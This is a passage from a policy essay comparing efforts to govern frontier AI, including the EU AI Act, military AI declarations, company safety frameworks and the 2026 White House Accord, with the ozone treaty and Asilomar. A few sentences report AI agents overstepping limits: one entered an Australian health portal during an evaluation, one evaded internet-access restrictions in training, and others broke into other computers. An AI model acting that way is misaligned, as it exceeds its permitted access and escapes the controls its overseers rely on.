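Whether a company applies an EU rule worldwide depends on how easily it can separate its European business. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $30 million and training a separate model for Europe would cost $200 million. The developer will test one model and sell it everywhere, so Americans get a tested model even if their government rejects the rule. If the EU instead bans a feature that earns $500 million elsewhere, and switching it off for European users costs $50 million, the developer will do that and keep the feature everywhere else.

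When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights under the law to its customers around the world. But Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had contracts with its Irish subsidiary that would have brought them under the law.

Tests on a frontier model resemble the first case. Most large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. This is some evidence that European rules influence companies whose government dislikes them, but it is weaker because the signatories were already testing their models before the Act applied.

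The EU's market also gives it little leverage over a model that a company never sells there. A developer can release a model elsewhere first or keep it for its own research. This is a serious gap, because the OpenAI agent entered the Australian health portal during an internal evaluation.

Other governments have copied the EU's approach more readily than its penalties. Like the EU's law, South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on riskier systems and on models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Japan passed an AI law in 2025 with no fines.

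In July 2026 the EU postponed part of its own law by 16 months. The delay covers the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, but not the duties for general-purpose models. American pressure may have contributed, since Trump had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

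However, European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Participants in the July discussion counted the approval of the first standard among that summer's successes, only weeks before the duties were due to begin. Whatever the cause, a postponed rule is harder to present as an example to other countries.

### The Council of Europe convention

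The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members.

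The United States is only an observer at the Council of Europe, but it took part in the negotiations over the AI treaty and opposed automatic duties for private companies. The final text requires governments to apply the treaty to their own use of AI, but lets each government decide how to deal with the risks from companies. It also exempts activities that protect national security. Campaigners argued that these exceptions left out much of the AI that affects people.

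This is the clearest case of negotiators softening a text partly to keep the United States involved. European states that wanted stronger duties gave them up in return for a US signature, which the next administration has not followed with ratification. A stricter treaty might have lost other governments too, since the United States was not alone in wanting flexibility in how the treaty applied to companies.

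### The American declaration on military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the closest thing in AI diplomacy to a first move by a leading state. The text, as reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for military AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The declaration is not binding, and the Defense Department already had its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, so the United States gave up little.

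The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States removed the nuclear norms before other governments endorsed the text, according to CNAS (2024), an American think tank. The declaration therefore lost one of its most specific restraints at about the time it began to spread. On 1 November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, announced that 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Three weeks later Vergun (2023) reported 47 endorsing states in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*.

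By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the political declaration on responsible military use of AI. They made up fewer than a third of UN members and did not include China or Russia. That month, officials from 60 countries met in Washington and planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The other four chairs do not seem to have continued it.

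American policy has also moved away from the declaration. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 allows "any lawful use" of military AI, with no further limits, and a presidential memorandum in June ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how it uses their products. A first move persuades other states partly because it is hard to reverse, but a new president could abandon the declaration without repealing any law.

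### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which has continued in a weaker form since the United States withdrew.

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
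| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

China rejected the Seoul text mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed much the same principle. China evidently found it easier to accept the idea as one of two great powers than in a text sponsored by middle powers. The nuclear powers behaved similarly in 2025, when Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. All of them voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), although several had unilaterally promised human control.

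At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the text on the day. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later listed 45. The fall from more than sixty looks like the effect of losing the United States. Some attendees supported that reading, telling Reuters that uncertainty about relations with Washington had made governments hesitate to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). This fits the threshold example, in which small states wait for a large one.

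But the new text was also more concrete than the earlier ones, which made some governments uncomfortable. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" with their adversaries. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five states that left the landmine treaty because of Russia, are missing from the Spanish list. They may have worried about Russia, about offending Washington, or both.

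The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken military AI to the UN General Assembly. The United States supported their first resolution in 2024 but voted against the second in October 2025, calling it a step towards "a global governance regime". The second resolution passed, and the UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, according to GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). A formal process may have to wait because the separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without a mandate to negotiate. Just Security had predicted that, in that case, supporters of a treaty would turn to the Assembly, which would be unlikely to run two formal processes on military AI at once.

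### What American support changed

| Instrument | US position | Did negotiators weaken it to win US support? | What governments or companies did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul texts | Signed | No clear sign | Safety institutes and a scientific report, but no risk thresholds |
| Paris statement | Refused | Safety had shrunk, without winning US support | No clear change on safety |
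| New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Possibly | No clear change so far |
| UN panel and dialogue | Opposed from 2026 | No clear sign | One report and one meeting |
| EU AI Act | Opposed | US pressure may have contributed to the delay | Most large developers signed the code of practice |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Yes, on private companies | No clear change |
| US Political Declaration | Launched, then abandoned | The US wrote it, and dropped the nuclear clause | Meetings until 2025 |
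| REAIM texts | Endorsed two, not the third | No clear sign | No clear change |

Apart from the United States' own Political Declaration, none of these instruments needed American support to be adopted. The UN bodies had a majority behind them, the EU could legislate alone, and a summit host needs only willing signatories. American support did affect how many governments joined. It also affected how long a process lasted, but that depended mostly on whether anyone else was running it. Two middle powers ran REAIM, which continued despite losing about a quarter of its endorsements, while the Political Declaration depended on Washington and stopped.

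The record offers less evidence on whether American support changes conduct, because governments could comply with most of the texts without doing anything new. The clearest changes came from projects with staff and a task, such as the safety institutes and the scientific report, which began while the United States was taking part. Only the EU has imposed enforceable duties on frontier developers without American approval, and those duties do not limit training.

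## How a small number of developers helps or hinders a norm

The EU has placed legal duties on frontier developers, but most of what these companies do about safety comes from voluntary promises. Because there are few of them, governments can more easily bring them into an agreement and monitor them, which helps a norm take hold. But the small number also hinders it by giving each company more influence over its own government and more to lose if it holds back and a rival doesn't.

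The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups often lobby better than large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $8 billion, and a $50 million campaign would make the rule 5 percentage points less likely to pass. If the industry has four equal companies, each would lose $2 billion from the rule, so the campaign is worth $100 million to each and a single company will pay for it. If the industry has 400 equal companies, the campaign is worth only $1 million to each, and none will pay for it alone. The same arithmetic applies to companies that expect to gain from a rule.

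Companies also gain influence from what they know. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked in 2022. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that people learn to evaluate frontier systems by building them, so governments come to rely on the developers' judgement. The paper compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees, acting for the American aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis for the plane, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019.

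### The American ban on CFC sprays

The international agreement to protect the ozone layer also depended on a few large companies. Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists only five American producers of CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the largest, DuPont, had over half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

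DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. Its customers moved faster. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required warning labels. Sunstein (2007) reports that American consumers cut their demand for aerosols by more than half, and thinks they did so because skin cancer was easy to imagine and sprays were easy to give up.

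In March 1978 the US government banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays. Propellants had made up over half of American CFC consumption, and the ban cut propellant use by about 95%, according to the Federal Register (1993). Sweden had announced a ban two months earlier, EarthSky reports, but the United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, so its decision mattered far more.

Few other governments followed. The European Community rejected a ban, and its producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost 20% of the world market as a result. AI developers fear a similar loss if they pause alone.

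### DuPont's changes of position

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to restrict other uses of CFCs, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against the plan. Pressure for regulation soon eased because new scientific reports lowered estimates of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration disliked regulation.

DuPont also stopped funding research into substitutes. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, attributes this to Reagan's election, which removed the threat of new rules. The company said customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal. Both accounts imply that substitutes had no market unless governments were likely to restrict CFCs.

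In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that this alone broke the industry's united front. DuPont's scientists had calculated that growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the 1978 cut, and that further growth would seriously deplete the ozone layer. The company also had commercial reasons. It expected strict American regulation if it did nothing, and CFCs had become barely profitable. It thought substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them.

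DuPont still wanted assurance that a treaty would not favour its European competitors. It argued that there was no immediate crisis and preferred a transition of 20 or 30 years. It changed its mind again in March 1988, when an international panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week the company announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," the environmental lawyer David Doniger said in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The substitutes eventually earned DuPont more than its CFCs had, according to CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007).

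### From Vienna to Montreal

From 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban CFC sprays. It already had such a ban, so an international one would have required almost no change from it. Governments could not agree, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 mainly committed them to research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the convention left restrictions to later protocols. Two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957.

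Serious negotiations on limiting CFCs began in December 1986. The United States wanted a 95% cut and the European Community only a freeze. They compromised on a 50% cut by 1998, and in September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The protocol could take effect only once eleven states together accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. By contrast, any forty states could bring the landmine treaty into force.

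Negotiators also used trade restrictions to make staying out costly. The original text in UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Members were later to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries, and they had to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to them. Members could exempt a non-member that could show it met the limits. These measures became more effective as more countries joined, because each new member left non-members with one fewer market.

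Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to need more. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to help them. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund had a budget of $160 million for its first three years and has $965 million for 2024–2026. Almost every country now belongs to the protocol, and none has withdrawn.

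### What explains the ozone agreement

Sunstein thinks the United States led because restraint served its own interests. He cites an EPA estimate from the time of how much the country would gain, in 1985 dollars, from the Montreal Protocol's limits.

| Who applies the limits | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | 50% |
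| The United States alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion | 49% |
| All members of the protocol | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | 1.2% |

By these figures, the limits were worth adopting for the United States whatever other countries did, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. But acting alone would only have delayed the damage, because other countries' growing use would have destroyed nearly as much ozone by 2100. The figures depend on uncertain forecasts of skin cancer over nearly two centuries. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), questions whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all.

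American leadership explains part of the result. The 1978 ban did not start a cascade, and nine years passed before the main producing countries agreed to cut production. But the ban gave American companies less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for substitutes. American negotiators also insisted on a deep cut despite months of opposition, and without them the protocol might only have frozen production.

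Industry interest better explains both the timing and the positions governments took. Britain opposed strict limits while its largest producer, ICI, was earning well from CFC exports. After 1987, ICI invested in HFCs, which do not harm ozone, while DuPont also expanded production of HCFCs, which harm it less than CFCs do. European governments, except France, then pressed for earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States wanted. In both periods, governments tended to side with their leading companies, and those companies could help or obstruct the agreement depending on what they planned to sell.

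Science was necessary for the Montreal Protocol but not sufficient. When governments signed it, researchers still disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and aircraft measurements confirmed the role of chlorine only afterwards. Public concern led to the American ban on CFC aerosols in 1978, but the public in most of Europe was fairly indifferent at the time. DuPont probably came to support controls mainly because of the threat of American regulation, and substitutes made the change affordable.

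*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help, and warns that AI moves faster and involves more kinds of actors. The lack of an alternative is probably the most serious difference. DuPont could sell another chemical that did the same job, but a developer barred from building superintelligence has no equivalent product to sell. The ozone case is more encouraging for rules on testing. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly would lose little from such a rule, and might gain if the rule forced careless competitors to spend as much on testing.

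### Scientists set the rules at Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying the new DNA might spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions matched to the danger, but that the riskiest should wait.

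Researchers seem to have kept to the pause even though no government had ordered it. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scientists' conclusions into detailed guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Several other governments issued similar rules. The scientists had started the norm before any state did, and conditions on public funding helped to enforce it.

The circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of the researchers were academics who competed for discoveries rather than customers. The guidelines did not legally bind companies working with their own money, although many followed them. Berg later warned that such an agreement has to come early, before companies dominate a field. Companies already dominate AI. Chesterman reports that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates now go into industry, up from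 about 20% two decades ago.

The Asilomar meeting also shows a disadvantage of letting researchers write the rules. The organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. AI developers that write their own rules can narrow the agenda in the same way.

### Company promises on frontier AI

Anthropic published the first major safety framework for frontier AI in September 2023. Such a framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will use if tests find them. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

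In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to publish safety frameworks, set their own limits on acceptable risk, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The signatories included Meta, xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu, and a few others joined later. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

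Barkett and colleagues object that the same companies write, apply and enforce these policies. A company under commercial pressure may follow its own procedures and still accept a little more risk each time nothing goes wrong, much as NASA did with the faulty seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The historical cases they studied all ended in disaster, so they show how this drift happens but not how often it ends that way.

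Companies can also rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

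Anthropic's reasoning resembles that of a state in an assurance game, which can restrain itself more safely when it has a lead. But a company rarely has a significant lead in a close race, when it is most tempted to neglect safety. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one of them would be obliged to pause at any time. That company would also have to judge the size of its own lead, and would have an incentive to underestimate it to avoid pausing.

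### Calls for a slower pace

The incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 led several companies to pause some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside cybersecurity tests and a several-week pause in riskier kinds of training.

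On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Employees of AI companies also made the case in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

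Others were less enthusiastic. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The companies that replied to Amodei's essay were most receptive to outside evaluation, the proposal that required the least of them. Evaluators may find problems and embarrass a company, but they do not oblige it to slow down. Coordinating the pace of development would be harder, partly because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break American antitrust law. Companies would probably need the government's permission, which would give the state a role even in a voluntary slowdown.

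OpenAI went further later that month, after one of its agents evaded restrictions on internet access during training. It stopped that training run and paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was a sacrifice, but its competitors did not pause too. Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's pause becoming public, though it restricted access at first.

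### The White House Accord and state laws

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At each company, an internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and a board committee oversees the arrangement.

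Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two auditors could approve very different safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with Trump's June order on voluntary government review of new models.

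The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the companies met officials to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" for the board committee to meet by that date. Outsiders can at least check whether a company met a deadline to hire an auditor, which they could not do with a general promise to be careful.

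California and New York have gone further and passed laws. California's took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours.

| Step | Does it bind anyone? |
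|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody in law |
| Company safety frameworks | Large developers must follow their own under California law, but can change them |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody, since the employees who signed cannot commit their companies |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the replies | Nobody in law, though Anthropic and OpenAI made public promises |
| Company pauses, 2026 | Only the company that pauses, for as long as it chooses |
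| White House Accord, 2026 | Nobody in law |
| California law | Large developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York law, from 2027 | Large developers, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

California has turned the voluntary practice of publishing a framework into a legal duty, but it lets the companies decide most of its content. A developer that publishes a strict framework is legally bound to follow it, so the law may encourage vague ones. A fine of $1 million is also very small for a company with billions in revenue.

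The federal government may weaken these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered "onerous", according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In the 1970s Oregon and New York also acted on CFCs before the federal government, which then adopted a national ban instead of trying to stop them.

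### Chinese and open-weight developers

No Chinese company signed the White House Accord. But Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made similar voluntary promises through an industry association. Chinese law goes further than American federal law in one respect, by requiring companies that offer chatbots to the public to assess their security and register them with the authorities. The required tests deal largely with political and other forbidden content, so they reveal little about whether a model could help build a weapon.

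Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. These open-weight models are not far behind the best American systems. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

Open weights reduce the advantage of having only a few developers. After an accident, a company can switch off a model or add safeguards if it has kept the weights private, but it can't recall published copies, and users can remove the safeguards from them. The company may not even learn of an accident involving a published copy, so many accidents would go unreported even if companies had a duty to report them. Governments can still deal with a few companies before release, but afterwards they would have to deal with everyone who holds a copy.

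Countries outside the ozone agreement posed a similar problem, because their production could have grown as members cut theirs. The Montreal Protocol used trade measures and money to address this. Belfield's proposed chip treaty could use similar measures if it required tests before developers publish weights. But a trade ban works less well on published weights, which anyone can copy, than on chemicals, which have to be shipped.

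### Can companies start a norm?

Companies can start a norm before states do, at least when it concerns procedure. Anthropic published its safety framework eight months before the Seoul commitments and two years before California made such frameworks compulsory. The EU's code of practice also calls for developers to have one. Governments had been discussing AI risks throughout, so they did not simply copy companies, but they did adopt a practice that companies had already tried.

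In the ozone case, the main producers were less helpful. Johnson Wax acted before the federal government did, but it bought CFCs and could replace them cheaply. DuPont, which made them, resisted for over a decade. This suggests looking for early support among companies that use a technology or could easily do without the restricted part of it. Banks and hospitals, for instance, could insist on independent tests before they buy an AI system, and would lose little by doing so.

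### Whom do companies' rules favour?

Companies have sometimes sought rules that favour them over smaller competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the large chemical producers gained as a group from the ozone agreement, while small producers, especially in developing countries, lost. Developing countries wanted access to the new technology, but the agreement did not require companies to license it. The US Congress taxed windfall profits from CFCs, which took back part of the large producers' gain.

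AI rules could have a similar effect because audits have fixed costs. An audit that costs $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The companies that signed the White House Accord will also develop standards together, and could choose ones that their competitors find hard to meet. Rules can avoid much of this by exempting small developers from the main duties, as California's law does with a revenue threshold.

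The large companies also disagree about which rules they want. OpenAI called in September 2026 for mandatory national regulation, which might replace stricter state laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, had earlier helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with over $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Meta publishes open models, and Zuckerberg wants fewer barriers for them. It is therefore more accurate to say that companies seek rules that suit their own business than that incumbents seek regulation.

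A rule can be good even if companies support it out of self-interest. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that governments look for companies that would gain from regulation and form alliances with them, which they call coalitions of "the green and the greedy". For AI, the most likely partners are companies that already spend heavily on safety and sell to cautious customers. These companies will probably support audits and incident reports, but they have much less reason to support a limit on training, since it would restrict their own best product.

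### Does voluntary restraint need a state behind it?

Voluntary restraint can succeed for a while. Biologists held back for several months before Asilomar, American consumers gave up many sprays before the ban, and OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without a government order. In each case the restraint was brief, required little sacrifice, or protected the people who exercised it. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it has its own reasons to stop and fix the problem.

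Restraint that lasts longer and mainly benefits others has a worse record. DuPont had identified safer substitutes for its chemicals but could not sell them at several times the price until governments made the old ones scarce. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause while nothing obliged its rivals to pause too. It may have been right that pausing alone would achieve little, which supports the view that companies cannot sustain such a limit by themselves.

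A government does not always have to legislate first. DuPont changed its position when it expected regulation, before the protocol existed, and the biologists knew that governments might step in if they did nothing. A credible threat of regulation can therefore make voluntary promises more reliable. The Trump administration has tried to block US state laws while asking companies to police themselves, so companies have less to fear if they break the accord.

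## Whether public opinion has to change first

Companies keep their safety promises more reliably when they expect regulation, but a government must first be willing to regulate. Many campaigners think governments won't be willing until voters demand it. Nuzzo (2020) points out in *Strategic Democratic Leaders and Constraint* that political scientists disagree on this. Scholars of international relations argue that the public constrains democratic leaders, while scholars of political behaviour find that public opinion on foreign policy often has little influence.

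### Four possible orders of events

Public opinion may change first, with governments then adopting a norm to win votes from citizens who want it. Or leaders may move first and bring citizens with them, since people often take their opinions from elite cues, or signals from politicians and experts. Campaigners and scientists may also persuade officials directly while most people pay no attention. Or public opinion may only rule out some choices, leaving leaders free to choose among the rest.

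These possibilities would leave different evidence. If opinion moves governments, polls should shift before policy does, and politicians who learn of the shift should change their positions. If leaders move opinion, polls should shift after a leader speaks, mostly among that leader's supporters. If campaigners persuade officials directly, policy should change while polls stay flat or few people have heard of the issue. If opinion limits what leaders can do, records of private meetings should show them rejecting options because the public would not accept them.

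Whether public opinion or policy changed first does not always show which caused the other. A president may act before opinion shifts because he expects it to, and a disaster can change the minds of voters and officials in the same week. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling randomly chosen politicians different things about public opinion, but they learn only what politicians say they would do in a hypothetical situation.

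### Experiments on politicians

*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. The members read about a crisis in which ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border to take hostages, and some had escaped back to Lebanon. The government was considering attacking their bases, and the security establishment was divided. Some members read that more than 75% of voters wanted the attack, and the rest read that more than 75% opposed it.

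According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, the researchers reached 288 current and former members in 2015, and 87 took part. About three quarters of the participants had left parliament, and left-wing parties were overrepresented. Support for the attack was 16 percentage points higher among members who read that the public wanted it. With so few participants, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Members also expected a government that defied the public to face severe political consequences.

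The members also read that the media had covered the crisis extensively and that citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. The experiment therefore combined a large majority with high salience (how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues), so it does not show how politicians respond to a majority that stays quiet.

In 2022, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia published a similar experiment on British members of parliament. MPs who learned that the public supported military patrols in the South China Sea were 19 points more likely to support them. In *Atomic responsiveness* (2025), Smetana, Sukin and colleagues compare this result with others and add an experiment on nuclear weapons. They asked 103 British parliamentarians and 826 government employees to imagine advising their country's leader after Iran had killed thousands of troops and civilians in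 an attack that included nerve gas. Some participants read that 81% of citizens supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81% opposed one.

| Who took part | Decision | Rise in support when the public was in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Knesset members | Attack on bases in Lebanon | 16 points |
| British MPs (Chu and Recchia) | Patrols in the South China Sea | 19 points |
| US military officers (Erik Lin-Greenberg) | Operations in Somalia | 15 points |
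| British parliamentarians (Smetana and colleagues) | Nuclear strike on Iran | 16 points, from 19% to 35% |
| British government employees (Smetana and colleagues) | Nuclear strike on Iran | 16 points, from 26% to 42% |
| US government employees (Smetana and colleagues) | Nuclear strike on Iran | 23 points, from 34% to 57% |

The similar results make it unlikely that the Knesset finding was a fluke. But in the Iran experiment, public support differed by 62 points between the two versions (81% versus 19% at most). If the effect is proportional, a ten-point change in opinion would change the advice of only about three or four officials in a hundred. The government employees came from an online survey panel, and few of them would ever advise a president.

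Public opinion had less effect in the scenario where participants considered retaliating for North Korea's use of nuclear weapons. Support rose by only 9 to 11 points, and the increase was statistically significant only among British government employees. Participants seem to have given military considerations more weight once another country had broken the norm.

In a third scenario, participants judged whether India's prime minister would carry out a nuclear threat against Pakistan. Among British government employees, 83% thought he likely would when the Indian public supported a strike, and 58% thought so when the public opposed one. If public support makes promises more credible as well as threats, visible support for a limit on AI could make a government's commitment more believable to its rival.

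Public opinion may also affect elite preferences on issues other than military force. Peez and Bethke, in *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?*, ran an experiment on American sanctions against Russia in 2022. Smetana and colleagues report that public opinion affected the preferences of foreign policy practitioners in that experiment too. But in each of these experiments, the researchers told participants what the public thought. Real officials often misjudge public opinion, so it can change without their noticing.

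### Elections and the image of a leader

Voters can also change policy by electing different politicians instead of persuading the current ones. Tomz and colleagues tested this with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Israelis compared pairs of imaginary parties, and Americans compared pairs of candidates. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

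The Israeli respondents had to identify which policies differed between the two parties before they chose. Real voters may not know where a candidate stands on a treaty, so the experiment probably overstates how often such issues decide a vote.

Leaders also have a reason to defy popular opinion. Friedman (2022) argues that voters judge a leader's character as well as his policies, and that presidential candidates sometimes take unpopular positions on foreign policy to show attractive personal traits. He supports this with a survey experiment, archival records and three decades of presidential voting. A president might therefore reject a popular limit on AI to avoid looking weak.

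Other evidence suggests that officials listen mainly to a small circle. Page and Jacobs's *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?* describes a long-standing argument that the public cannot make sensible decisions about foreign policy. Their own 2005 statistical study found that American officials' views followed those of internationally oriented business leaders most closely, then those of experts, and the public's much less. The study cannot fully separate influence from agreement, since officials and business leaders may read the same news and reach the same conclusions. But if business leaders do have this much influence, AI developers may affect American policy more than a majority of the public does.

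### How officials can turn the public against a treaty

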